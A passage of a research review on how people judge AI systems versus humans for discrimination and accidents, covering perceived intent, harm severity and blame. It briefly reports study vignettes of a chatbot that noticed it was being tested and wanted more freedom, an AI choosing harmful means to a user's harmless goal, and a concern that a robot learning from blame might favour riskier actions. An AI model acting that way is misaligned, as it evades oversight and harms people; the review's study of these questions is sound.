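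Chinese participants show a similar pattern. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, had 176 people read about three cases of discrimination, each by either a human manager or an AI system. The decision-maker favours graduates of prestigious universities in one case, lays off mostly people over 35 in another, and promotes almost no women in the third. Participants answered 15 questions on a seven-point scale about their moral judgement of the decision, their emotions and what they would do in response. The average across all 15 was lower for the AI system in every case: 4.14 against 5.05 for education, 4.39 against 5.30 for age and 4.49 against 5.28 for gender.

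This average combines ratings of moral judgement, emotion and intended action, not severity. The gap was about half a point for moral judgement (5.18 for humans, 4.68 for AI) but more than a point for emotion (5.32 and 4.24) and intended action (5.15 and 4.00). Moral judgement is the closest of the three to a rating of harm. If the gap is even smaller for harm itself, studies of outrage will overstate how differently people rate severity.

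Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker response to mind perception, which is how far people credit an entity with agency (planning and acting) and experience (feeling). They tried to strengthen the response by changing participants' beliefs about AI before participants read about the biased hiring. In one experiment, 232 people read either a short history of machines or a text meant to raise perceived agency. For the AI groups, this text reported that a chatbot had realised it was being tested and said that AI wants more freedom. For the human groups, it described people with unusual insight into themselves. In a second experiment, 200 people read either a history of chairs or a text about AI systems (or people, for the human groups) with a rich emotional life.

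The text about AI and agency raised the average moral response to the AI system's discrimination from 4.79 to 5.30, and the text about AI and emotion raised it from 4.11 to 4.89. The texts about humans made no significant difference. In each experiment, the gap between moral responses to the human and to the AI system shrank by about three-quarters.

It is less certain that agency and experience have separate effects. The text about agency also said that the chatbot appeared to be conscious, which could have led people to think it had feelings too. In a separate questionnaire, perceptions of agency and experience were highly correlated (0.83). Hu and colleagues also strengthened the moral response with a combined programme that made the AI seem more human and raised people's expectations of it.

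These results seem to conflict with those of Bigman and colleagues, who found that making the hiring algorithm more humanlike did not increase outrage. Their description may not have been very persuasive. Even the humanlike algorithm averaged only 40 out of 100 for how human it seemed, and an AI that asks for freedom suggests a mind much more strongly. The results may also differ because the Chinese scale measured more than outrage.

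### Incidents that really happened

Most of the hiring cases are invented, and researchers may have chosen details that make a human look especially bad. The psychologist Daniel Shank and his co-authors have used real events instead. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (Giroux, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Shank and DeSanti in which people judged seven such incidents, including one in which a passport photo system registered Asian people's open eyes as closed. Participants regarded the incidents as moral violations and held the AI moderately responsible.

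For *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) took encounters in which people had reported an AI doing something morally wrong and wrote nearly identical versions with a human culprit. Participants rated the humans' behaviour as more wrong and more intentional, and blamed the humans more. As in most of this research, participants did not rate how harmful the behaviour was.

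In a second study, Wilson and colleagues also showed participants the contrasting version, so someone rating the human could see the same story with an AI. This made no significant difference. In one of their studies, Bigman and colleagues had the same people rate two discriminating companies, one with a human screener and one with an algorithm. Negative judgements of the company, which combined blame, punishment and anger, averaged 59.7 for the human and 54.4 for the algorithm. The gap therefore can't come entirely from separate groups interpreting the scale differently.

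Wilson and colleagues' participants also explained their ratings in their own words. They often said the AI was merely programmed and so didn't mean to do what it did. They were more divided about humans. Some held the person fully responsible, while others excused the behaviour as a mistake.

### Whether the victim seems less hurt

People might also be less angry at an algorithm because they think its victims suffer less. An applicant rejected by a prejudiced manager has arguably been insulted as well as denied a job. But as Bigman and colleagues point out, one algorithm can discriminate against thousands of people, so its total harm could easily be greater.

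The best evidence that people see less damage when a machine discriminates comes from Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026), in *When AI is sexist*. They showed 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States an invented news report about discrimination against women by AI systems, discrimination against women by human experts or officials, or an unrelated topic. Participants then rated their agreement with three statements, such as that AI systems (or industry experts) "can damage women's physical, mental, or emotional health". In Türkiye, agreement averaged 5.56 out of 7 for the human experts and 4.52 for AI. Agreement was also lower for AI in the United States, although the evidence for a difference was weaker (*p* = 0.036).

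Participants seem to have recognised the AI's discrimination and still thought AI less dangerous to women. When asked how much discrimination the report described, the Turkish groups gave similar answers (5.80 for AI and 6.06 for humans), and the difference was not significant in the United States either.

However, the statements are about what AI systems or experts *can* do to women, not how badly the women in the report fared. Someone could think that a woman suffers equally whether an AI system or a human rejects her, but that biased humans are far more common. Akay and colleagues mention prevalence as a possible explanation, but did not test why the ratings differed.

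Another possibility is that people think an algorithm's victims have less to complain about because the algorithm may have been right. In Bigman and colleagues' first study, participants rated the algorithm as about twice as objective as the human (51.0 against 25.5 out of 100) and its conduct as somewhat less discriminatory (80.2 against 89.1), although both had given women lower ratings. Some participants may have suspected that an objective system had found a real difference between the candidates. A later study casts doubt on this, because participants were no more likely to agree that men are statistically better at maths after an algorithm had discriminated than after a human had. That is only one belief, but it is an obvious way to justify a software company's preference for men.

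Women's ratings are the closest evidence to how victims judge the harm, and the results are mixed. Akay and colleagues' samples were mostly women, and the researchers found no sign that women and men differed in how much less threatening they considered AI. But in the large British replication by Bigman and colleagues, men were clearly less outraged when a machine discriminated, while the effect among women was borderline (*p* = 0.052). This comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating. If the result is replicated, a dataset with few raters from the affected group would exaggerate the difference between human and machine.

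Neither the recruiter nor the algorithm had denied any of these women a job. Bigman and colleagues leave open whether people become more or less depressed and anxious when an algorithm rejects them than when a person does. People who rate the algorithm's discrimination as less harmful could therefore be right or wrong about how it affects the victims.

### Type of harm and apparent motive

The discrimination stories differ from the accident stories in two ways. The victim usually loses an opportunity rather than being physically injured. Also, a recruiter who keeps marking women down appears to have a motive, whereas a driver who swerves away from a falling tree does not. Either difference could explain why people judge the human more harshly than the machine in the discrimination stories.

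*Perceptions of violations by artificial and human actors* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) compared humans and artificial agents across moral foundations, which are broad categories of wrong such as harm, oppression and subversion. Participants blamed artificial agents less across these categories. Hu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Guidi and colleagues in which people punished an AI less than a human for detonating bombs that killed people, so physical harm alone doesn't make people harsher on the machine. But blame and punishment are different from ratings of how severe the harm was, and people may give an AI a shorter prison sentence only because prison makes little sense for it.

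Other stories by Hidalgo and colleagues involve roughly the same type of wrong, disrespect for national symbols, but differ in apparent intent. When a human or a robot cleaned a bathroom with a national flag, people judged the human's act more deliberate and more wrong. When a stadium announcer or an algorithm played the wrong national anthem, people saw it as an accident. They didn't judge the human's act more wrong, and they liked the human more than the algorithm. In a story about demolishing a school, people judged the human and the robot equally intentional and their actions equally wrong. These results would make sense if motive matters most, but the stories also differ in other ways, and people rated wrongness rather than harm severity.

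Motive explains only part of the difference between how people judge humans and machines. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which prescription errors caused less dissatisfaction when a robot pharmacist made them than when a human did, even though such errors have no apparent motive. Hidalgo and colleagues' analysis suggests that the type of harm also matters. Differences in attributed intention explained most of why people judged humans more harshly in cases of unfairness, but not why they judged machines more harshly in cases of physical harm.

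None of these experiments varies motive and type of harm independently for both humans and machines. Bigman and colleagues came closest when they described the algorithm's makers, but they changed the apparent motive only for the algorithm, and every story was about discrimination. A complete test would also need a recruiter who excludes women through a clerical error and a driver who runs someone over on purpose, each paired with a machine that does the same. It would also have to ask participants how badly the victim was harmed.

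## How perceived intent changes the rating of harm

People tend to think a loss is bigger when they believe somebody caused it on purpose. The experiments that show this compare one human with another, but they suggest a prediction about machines. People usually attribute less intent to a machine than to a human who does the same thing, so they should rate the harm it causes as less severe. This prediction fits the results for discrimination reasonably well, but fits those for car accidents poorly.

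### The same loss, done on purpose

In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, Ames and Fiske (2013) used pairs of stories that described the same loss but different intent. In one study, 80 people read about the chief executive of a profit-sharing company whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. He made the investment by mistake in one version, and in the other he deliberately chose a bad one so that the employees would work harder for profits in future. Participants rated the harm to the employees from 0 to 100. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, the ratings were 39% higher when the executive acted deliberately.

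That result could be sensible. A boss who cuts pay on purpose might do it again, and his staff may feel betrayed as well as poorer. People rating the harm from 0 to 100 can count the risk of another cut and the feeling of betrayal along with the lost pay.

A sum of money leaves much less room for interpretation than a severity rating. In another study, 55 people read about a town with a crippling water shortage. The resulting losses, such as $80 to replace medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, then appeared on a screen in quick succession, and participants estimated the total. The true total was $2,862. Participants who read that a man had diverted the river on purpose estimated $5,120 on average, 79% too high. The comparison group estimated $2,753, 4% too low.

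The man's motives can't change what the items add up to, so inflating the total is a plain mistake. Participants still made it when Ames and Fiske paid them to be accurate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* explains that participants also made it when they could punish the man in a separate space for punitive damages. This makes it harder to assume that the judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's taxi case kept punishment out of their awards, even though neither taxi driver meant any harm.

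Published accounts disagree about what the comparison group read. According to Scientific American, they read that the man diverted the river by accident. The Association for Psychological Science describes an ordinary drought instead, as does *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a blog post that gives the estimates in detail. If the drought version is right, as seems likely, the experiment changed both whether anybody caused the shortage and whether he meant to. It therefore can't show how people would have added up the losses from an accidental diversion by a man or a machine. The study of the chief executive isolates intent, but its measure of harm is less exact.

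Ames and Fiske think people exaggerate intended harm because they want to blame someone. On this account, a reader who is angry at the chief executive overestimates the loss because a bigger loss strengthens the case against him. In studies where the same person caused harm either by accident or on purpose, they measured "blame motivation", a combination of the desire to blame, condemn and punish. Blame motivation fully mediated the effect of intent, which means it statistically accounted for the whole difference in estimated harm between the two conditions. As with negative feeling about crashes, though, the influence could run the other way, and believing the loss was bigger could strengthen the wish to punish.

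Earlier researchers had inferred people's wish to blame from their ratings of how blameworthy someone was, but those ratings measure a judgement rather than a motive. In a second paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015), Ames and Fiske instead adapted methods for assessing motivation in animals. They regard the results as more direct evidence of a motive to blame. The results strengthen the case that the motive exists, though showing that it inflates people's estimates of harm is a further step.

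No direct replication of the 2013 studies seems to have appeared, but there is independent evidence for the broader claim that intent affects harm ratings. In one experiment in *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, about 330 Black and White participants rated the harm in a case of cultural appropriation. Their ratings averaged 4.49 when the person had bad intentions, 2.99 in a control version and 2.32 when the person had good intentions. The gap between bad and good intentions was about twice the gap between Black and White raters (3.76 against 2.79). However, being mocked is arguably worse than being clumsily admired, so these participants may not have been exaggerating the harm.

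### Pain that somebody meant

Intent can also change what the victim feels. In *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, Gray and Wegner (2008) gave people electric shocks to the wrist, at a voltage set for each person to be "very uncomfortable". Each participant believed that a partner in the next room was choosing their next task from two options, such as comparing musical tones or receiving a shock. The partner worked for the researchers.

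In the intentional group, the partner chose the shock and the participant received it. In the unintentional group, the partner chose the tones, but participants knew the system was swapping the two tasks without the partner's knowledge. Both groups saw on a screen that a shock was coming, so neither was more surprised.

Over the three main blocks of trials, the group given intended shocks rated their discomfort at 3.62 out of 7, while the group given unintended shocks rated theirs at 3.00 (*p* = 0.03, 43 participants analyzed). The two groups had not differed in the practice blocks, when nobody had chosen the shocks. The unintentional group also got used to the shocks, as people normally do with repeated pain, but the intentional group did not.

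The study had so few participants that the size of the effect is very uncertain (95% interval about 0.05 to 1.2 points). If the effect is real, someone who rates an intended injury as more severe may be right about how much it hurts. By the same reasoning, an injury from a machine would hurt less than a deliberate injury from a human, but not less than an accidental one. Greater pain can't explain the inflated sums in the water-shortage study, because losing a crop costs the same whether or not someone ruined it on purpose.

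### Harm as something one mind does to another

In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) offer a more general reason why intent should affect how severe a harm seems. They argue that people perceive harm through a mental template in which an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable victim, rather than as an objective quantity of damage. The closer an event comes to this template, the more harmful it seems.

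An act that looks harmful seems more immoral, which Schein and Gray call dyadic comparison. In what they call dyadic completion, an act that looks immoral also seems more harmful, because people infer the suffering victim that their template of immorality requires.

Seeing intentional harm may lead people to infer a victim who can suffer. In a study described by Scientific American, participants read about Ann, a fictional patient in a persistent vegetative state. Those who read that a nurse had unplugged her food supply to make money thought Ann was more conscious and more able to feel pain than those who read that a nurse cared for her well. Participants also attributed more of a mind to Ann when the nurse cut off her food intentionally than when the nurse did so by accident. Results were similar when the victim was a corpse or a robot.

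The template needs two kinds of mind. Gray and Schein (2012), in *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies*, connect moral responsibility with perceived agency and moral rights with perceived experience. A driverless car shows little of either. If people see it as a weak agent, an injury it causes to a pedestrian should fit the template less well than one caused by a human driver, and should seem less harmful. Ames and Fiske's account leads to the same prediction, because someone who sees no point in blaming a car has less reason to build a case against it.

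The discrimination stories fit this prediction fairly well, but the four car accidents, in which the driverless car got the higher harm ratings, contradict it.

Defenders of the dyadic theory could reply in several ways. People may see the car's engineers, rather than the car, as the intentional agent. They may expect machines not to make mistakes, so an accident breaks a norm, seems more immoral and therefore seems more harmful. Or, surprisingly, they may think the car intended the harm more than the driver did. Each reply is plausible, but a theory that can accommodate both milder and harsher ratings for machines doesn't predict much until someone measures what people think of the agent. In *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, Pizarro and Tannenbaum raised a related worry about an earlier version of the theory. They found its simplicity appealing but suspected that it was too simple to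 explain several findings about moral judgement.

### A model of wrongness

Hidalgo and colleagues did measure it. They asked about intent as well as harm and wrongness in most of their stories, which gave them more than 27,000 individual responses. They used these to fit the same equation twice, once for human agents and once for machines:

*W* = *B*<sub>1</sub>*H* + *B*<sub>2</sub>*I* + *B*<sub>3</sub>*HI*

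plus a constant and an error term. Here *W* is the wrongness rating, *H* is the harm rating and *I* is perceived intent, all on scales from 0 to 1. On the wrongness scale, 0.5 is neutral and higher means more wrong. The last term multiplies harm by intent, which allows harm to matter more when the act seems deliberate.

| | Machines | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (*B*<sub>1</sub>) | 0.345 | 0.182 |
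| Intent (*B*<sub>2</sub>) | −0.168 | −0.163 |
| Harm × intent (*B*<sub>3</sub>) | 0.303 | 0.513 |

When intent is held fixed, predicted wrongness rises with harm at a slope of *B*<sub>1</sub> + *B*<sub>3</sub>*I*. For a near-accident, with *I* = 0.1, the slope is 0.345 + 0.030 = 0.375 for machines and 0.182 + 0.051 = 0.233 for humans. Increasing harm by half the scale therefore raises predicted wrongness by 0.19 for a machine's action and 0.12 for a human's.

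The human slope rises faster than the machine slope as intent increases. The two are equal when 0.345 + 0.303*I* = 0.182 + 0.513*I*, which gives *I* = 0.163 ÷ 0.210, or about 0.78. Hidalgo and colleagues also fitted a version that allows for some raters being harsher than others, and its coefficients put the crossing at about 0.86. In both versions, extra harm counts more against a human than a machine only when people think the act was almost entirely deliberate. Equal slopes don't mean that the two agents receive the same wrongness rating.

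The coefficients for intent are negative, which makes sense because the stories include good deeds. The slope of wrongness on intent is *B*<sub>2</sub> + *B*<sub>3</sub>*H*, so when an action does no harm, intending it makes it look less wrong. Intent makes a human's action look more wrong once harm passes about 0.32, but a machine's only once harm passes about 0.55. At a harm level of 0.9, intent affects the wrongness of a human's action nearly three times as much as a machine's (0.299 against 0.105).

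Hidalgo and colleagues sum this up by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it is a large one. Harm alone explains more than 40% of the variation in wrongness ratings for both humans and machines. Intent alone explains no more than 2% for either, partly because it makes good deeds look better and bad deeds look worse, and these effects cancel out. Even the equation with all three terms explains only 48% of the variation for humans and 43% for machines. Outcomes matter a great deal when people judge other people, too. Judgments of humans and machines differ mainly in how much the effect of harm depends on intent.

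### Why accidents look more intentional when a machine causes them

People also rate intent differently for humans and machines. They tend to think that a person either fully meant to do something or hardly meant it at all, whereas their ratings for machines form a single cluster between those extremes. They therefore rate bias as more intentional in a recruiter than in an algorithm, but swerving away from a falling tree as less intentional in a human driver than in a driverless car.

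In most of the stories, people saw the human's action as more intentional than the machine's. Hidalgo and colleagues count six exceptions, though they list seven: the four car accidents, the excavator that digs through a grave, the wrong national anthem and the demolished school. In these cases, people attributed little intent to either agent. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see an accident as misfortune when a human is driving and as an error when a machine is.

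Another possibility is that raters who are unsure whether a machine can intend anything choose an answer near the middle of the scale. That would raise the car's intent score in accidents and lower the algorithm's in discrimination cases, even if nobody believed that the car had meant to hit the pedestrian.

In the model, accidents by machines are judged more wrong mainly because harm affects wrongness ratings more when the agent is a machine. The driverless car's higher perceived intent explains little of the difference. Harm ratings for the accidents fall between about 0.4 and 0.75, and in that range the slope of wrongness on a machine's perceived intent is between −0.05 and +0.06. Raising perceived intent by 0.1 would therefore change wrongness by less than 0.01.

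Extra perceived intent could still raise the *harm* rating, as Ames and Fiske's work suggests. The dyadic theory would then correctly predict the direction of the effect in the car accidents. The effect would probably be small. If going from a mistake to a deliberate act raises estimated harm by 39%, and the effect is proportional, then a tenth of that change in perceived intent would raise it by about 4%. Most of the gaps in the car stories were also small. But this doesn't explain the tsunami story, where the algorithm's failed gamble seemed more harmful but no more intentional.

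People's demographics also affect how much intent they see in a machine. African American, Asian and Hispanic participants attributed more intent to machines than white participants, and people with a college degree attributed less than people with only a high school education. Each characteristic shifted ratings by only about 0.05, but the shifts can add up. Hidalgo and colleagues estimate that a religious Hispanic man would, on average, rate a machine's intent 0.16 higher than a non-religious white woman would.

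### When the agent changes every variable

The model treats harm and intent ratings as inputs, which Hidalgo and colleagues call a "heroic assumption", meaning one that even the people who make it don't believe. The assumption is a problem because they randomly assigned the agent, but not how harmful or intentional each participant thought the action was, and changing the agent changes harm and intent ratings as well as wrongness ratings.

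Random assignment made the driver and driverless-car groups comparable as a whole, but it doesn't make people in the two groups who gave the same harm rating comparable. Suppose that replacing the driver with a driverless car raises everyone's harm rating for the falling-tree accident by 0.1. People who rated the harm 0.6 with the car would then have rated it 0.5 with the driver, so they are more lenient about harm than people who rated it 0.6 with the driver. If these two smaller groups differ in how wrong they find the accident, part of the difference may come from who ended up in each group and not from how people weigh harm.

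The direction of influence is uncertain too. In the equation, wrongness depends on harm and intent, but dyadic completion implies that people who think an act is immoral will see more harm in it. A steep slope could mean that harm makes a machine's action seem more wrong, that wrongness makes it seem more harmful, or both. One version of the model adjusts for raters who are harsh in general, but this solves neither problem.

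The choice of stories may also affect the slopes. Stories with high intent ratings are mostly about discrimination, and those with low ratings are mostly about accidents. The apparently stronger effect of harm at high intent could therefore be partly due to a difference between unfairness and injury. The equation has no term for the type of story, so it can't separate this difference from the effect of intent.

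The coefficients are therefore best read as describing which ratings go together. They don't show how a wrongness rating would change if a researcher changed only perceived intent. They are even less informative about harm severity, because harm is one of the model's inputs rather than the outcome it explains.

### Describing a machine as having a mind

Changing what people believe about a machine before they judge it can give better evidence of causation. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, started from the idea that people see humans as high in both agency and experience, and machines as moderate in agency and low in experience. If this explains the difference in judgement, making a machine seem closer to a human on one of these dimensions should make people judge it more as they judge a human.

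The study recruited 719 people in the United Kingdom and kept the valid responses of 625. Everyone read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four versions of a machine, which combined high or low agency with high or low experience. Participants first rated Alice's mental capacities, then how wrong, harmful and intentional her actions were in nine stories, eight of which came from Hidalgo and colleagues' book. The stories included the falling tree, the failed tsunami evacuation and the grave.

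The results mostly matched those in the book, though the effects were smaller. With the four machine versions combined, the slope of wrongness on harm was 0.334 + 0.158*I* for machines and 0.204 + 0.226*I* for humans. At *I* = 0.1 this gives 0.350 and 0.227, close to the 0.375 and 0.233 from the American data. But the two lines would cross only at *I* = 1.9, and the scale ends at 1, so in the British data wrongness rose more steeply with harm for machines than for humans at every level of intent. The crossing at 0.78 in the book may come from its particular stories, or from its scale, which allowed actions to be rated as right, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked only how wrong the action was.

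In the simplified equations for the machine versions, the slope of wrongness on harm was 0.38 for low-agency machines at every level of intent. For high-agency machines it was 0.215 + 0.310*I*, where *I* is the intent rating, which is lower than 0.38 whenever intent is below 0.53. The median intent rating was 0.2, so for most responses, describing the machine as having more agency weakened the effect of harm on wrongness.

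For a severe accident, with harm at 0.9 and intent at 0.1, the equations predict a wrongness rating of 0.40 for a human, 0.44 for a high-agency machine and 0.56 for a low-agency machine. Most of the extra harshness towards the machine disappears when people think it can plan and control itself. Across all levels of harm and intent, the average gap between judgements of machines and humans falls from 0.068 to 0.030.

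Zhang and colleagues also conclude that intent matters more when a machine seems to have more agency, but this finding is less secure. In their simplified equations, high agency raises the slope of wrongness on intent from 0.222 to 0.346 at the median level of harm (0.4). However, those equations kept only terms that were significant in both of their statistical models, which excluded an interaction between agency and intent with a coefficient of −0.120. With that term restored, the change in slope at median harm is −0.120 + 0.310 × 0.4 = 0.004, or practically zero. In their other model, which accounts for differences between individual raters, the change is −0.317 + 0.403 × 0.4 = −0.156, so intent matters less for the high-agency machine. The evidence that agency reduces the weight on harm is stronger, because that term was clearly significant in both models.

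Experience had no consistent effect. It made harm count significantly more in one model but had a nonsignificant effect in the opposite direction in the other. This differs from Hu and colleagues' finding that a text about the emotional life of AI strengthened people's moral response to discrimination by AI. The two studies used different stories and measures, and both findings could be true. Zhang and colleagues suggest that particular feelings, such as guilt or remorse, might matter even if a general capacity to feel does not.

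Perceived agency may not be quite the same as the capacity for intent. One of the questions about Alice's agency was whether she could tell right from wrong. If people think a machine can do this, they may see its accident as a competent driver's bad luck, whereas they may feel that a machine without that knowledge should never have been on the road. They could then be more forgiving of the first machine because they trust it more, whatever they think about its intentions.

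The experiment used random assignment to vary beliefs about the machine, which the earlier model could not do, but its main outcome was still the wrongness rating. It shows that a description of the machine's mind can change how harm ratings relate to wrongness ratings. It doesn't establish that the same description changes how severe a pedestrian's injury seems.

People may see newer AI systems as more capable of intent than a driverless car. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI system whose user gave it a harmless goal. The system chose harmful means to reach that goal and caused financial losses. Participants rated the system as more of a cause than the user, more blameworthy and better able to foresee the outcome. Of their explanations, 26% referred to intent or foreseeability and 18% to a broken norm,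 so people evidently think in these terms about an AI system that makes its own plans. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that if people see more agency in such a system than in a car, they will judge its accidents more like a human's. Agent-type effects measured with driverless cars would then overstate how harshly people judge the system.

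## How blame for accidents is divided between humans and machines

People can shift blame from one party to another without thinking the victim is any more or less hurt. American courts depend on this when they apply comparative negligence, a rule that reduces a victim's award by her share of the fault. A woman who has lost $100,000 recovers $81,000 if the jury finds her 19% at fault and $60,000 if it finds her 40% at fault, but her loss is $100,000 either way.

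When a machine replaces a human, people have several reasons to assign blame differently but rate the harm as equally severe. In Malle's model of blame, which several of the researchers below use, people who judge an unintended harm ask whether the agent caused it, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. A driver and a driverless car can differ on all three even if the pedestrian suffers the same broken leg. Whether people blame the machine more or less than the human seems to depend largely on how many parties could have prevented the accident and which of them the researchers let people blame.

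### One driver in control

When a single driver is in control, people usually blame a machine more than a human for the same crash. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies, with 198 and 317 people. Each participant read several stories in which either a human or a machine made a mistake and crashed, then rated how much the driver was to blame for the crash and how much the driver had caused it. Some situations were simple, some complex, and some novel, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

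Participants blamed machines more than humans in novel and complex situations, even though people might be expected to forgive self-driving cars more readily in novel situations, where the cars have tended to struggle. Blame also varied with the kind of situation. In the second study, it averaged about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

One possible explanation is that people think machines drive better than humans, so a machine's crash falls further short of what they expect. Franklin and colleagues reject this because their participants thought a machine was more likely than a human to make a mistake. But they asked about this only after participants had read five stories about crashes. Most people have seen humans drive safely thousands of times and have little experience of self-driving cars, so five crashes could easily lower their opinion of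 machines more than their opinion of human drivers. The researchers think people may hold machines to a higher standard regardless of how well they expect machines to drive. Participants who trusted self-driving cars more also blamed the machine more, which fits this idea, though trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

A team at Cardiff University found that whether people blame a human driver or an autonomous system more depends on what the driver could have foreseen. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2024) showed 206 people in the United Kingdom six traffic situations, each with three endings: a near-miss, a collision without injuries and a collision with injuries. The text described both the human driver and the autonomous system as having an impeccable safety record. Participants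 blamed the autonomous system more in five of the situations. They blamed the human more in the sixth, in which pedestrians step out from in front of a stopped bus as the car goes around it.

The Cardiff researchers suspected that people expect a human to realise that passengers who have just got off a bus may cross the road, but expect a machine to react faster when there is no warning. They tested this on 200 more people with pairs of stories, each with a strong-warning and a weak-warning version. In one pair, a pedestrian at the kerb either faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out, or faces away and steps out backwards. In another, the car passes either a bus or a lorry. People blamed the human more when the warning was strong and the machine more when it was weak. The effect was small and its p-value (*p* = 0.032) was not far below the usual threshold for significance, so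 the study needs repeating, but the researchers' explanation fits the bus story better than a general prejudice against machines does. Participants' prior attitudes to self-driving cars were also almost unrelated to how much they blamed the car.

The outcome also affected blame. In the first experiment, participants blamed the machine more than the human only when there was a collision, and not after a near-miss, even though the car had swerved in the same way to avoid the same child. In the tsunami story, people likewise judged the algorithm more harshly only when its gamble failed. Worse outcomes therefore seem to raise blame more for a machine than for a human, at least in driving accidents.

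Much of the extra blame machines receive may come from what people assume when an account omits details. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) gave 2,647 people a deliberately vague account of a collision at a busy intersection. Blame averaged 64.0 out of 100 for a self-driving car and 59.8 for a taxi driver (*d* = 0.16). Participants then learned whether the driver or car had wanted to hit the other vehicle, had hit it intentionally, could have foreseen the crash, could have prevented it and had tried to prevent it. Average blame for the car and the driver then no longer differed, although the sample was large enough to detect a gap of the original size.

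This is good evidence that missing information matters, although the experiment was rather artificial. About half of the self-driving group read that the car had crashed on purpose. The story also didn't specify how badly the victim was hurt, so some of the original gap could have come from people imagining a worse injury when a machine was driving.

### Decisions outside driving

Outside driving, machines often get less blame than humans. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and knew about the pollution in only some versions. Either heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill, or a dry season left many people with serious health problems.

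When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. A difference in perceived intent doesn't easily explain this, because participants generally thought the robot knew about the pollution, and wanted to cause it, about as much as the other two did. The one exception was that they thought a robot that had knowingly made people ill knew somewhat less than an employee who had done the same. They also didn't seem to mean "knew" loosely, since they were no more inclined, given the choice, to say that the robot merely "had information".

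Stuart and Kneer also found that people blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when no one became ill. They suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. They also warn that a robot that learned from such blame might prefer actions with a higher risk of harm. But the evidence for this reversal is weak, because it comes from one story and the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.078). The Cardiff experiments, in which collisions increased the blame on machines relative to humans, covered many more situations.

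A meta-analysis supports the broader claim that people hold machines less responsible. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) compared how people respond to artificial agents and to human partners who perform equally well. Across 12 studies, people attributed less responsibility to the artificial agent (average difference −0.51, 95% interval −0.72 to −0.30, on a scale similar to Cohen's *d*). The difference was −0.63 in the nine online studies, where participants only imagined the interaction. It was −0.19 and not significant in the three laboratory studies with real interactions, but three studies are too few to show that the effect disappears in practice.

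This average doesn't overturn the findings about crashes. People in those 12 studies judged a partner they had dealt with, or imagined dealing with, rather than a stranger's car. Responsibility in the meta-analysis also included credit for good outcomes, and someone who gives a chatbot little credit for a success may still blame a driverless car heavily for hitting somebody.

### Two drivers, two mistakes

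Many cars now share the driving between a human and a machine, so a crash can involve mistakes by both. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) used stories about cars with a main driver and a backup driver who monitors the main one and can override it. Either driver could be human or machine. In every story, the car killed a pedestrian.

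In one kind of story, the main driver correctly stays on course and the backup swerves into the pedestrian. Only the backup has made a mistake, so participants blamed it. In the first study, making the mistake raised an agent's rating by about 64 points out of 100, and whether the agent was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In the other kind, the main driver fails to avoid the pedestrian and the backup fails to step in. Participants blamed the human more than the machine because they were lenient towards the machine. When both drivers were machines, blame averaged about 68 for each. When a machine had a human partner, its blame averaged 57 as the main driver and 53 as the backup, even though it had behaved in the same way.

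Awad and colleagues found this pattern in all five of their studies, but the human's extra blame varied widely. It was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, 11 when the stories looked like newspaper articles, and under 4 when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. In the last study, a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read the newspaper versions, and the gap was only 2.6 points. The researchers worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers, and say federal rules may be needed instead. The national sample is the best guide to how juries would behave, and it supports that worry much less than the early studies do.

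The human's role in the accident affects how blame is divided. When the other careless party was a jaywalking pedestrian, Rachlinski and Wistrich's judges assigned more fault to a self-driving taxi than to a human-driven one. A pedestrian can share the fault for a crash but, unlike a backup driver, can't be blamed for how the car was driven.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such preference for blaming humans. Their three studies, with 628 people in total, involved driving, medical and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and they blamed it to a similar extent whether it was a human or a machine. The more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

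The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. When only one driver had made a mistake, Awad and colleagues also found that blame depended on the mistake rather than on whether the driver was a human or a machine. Their backup driver also had the job of catching errors, whereas neither of Meier and colleagues' agents supervised the other. This difference in roles can't be the whole explanation, because Awad and colleagues' human drew more blame as the main driver too. But an effect as small as the one in the national sample could easily go undetected in three studies with 628 participants in total.

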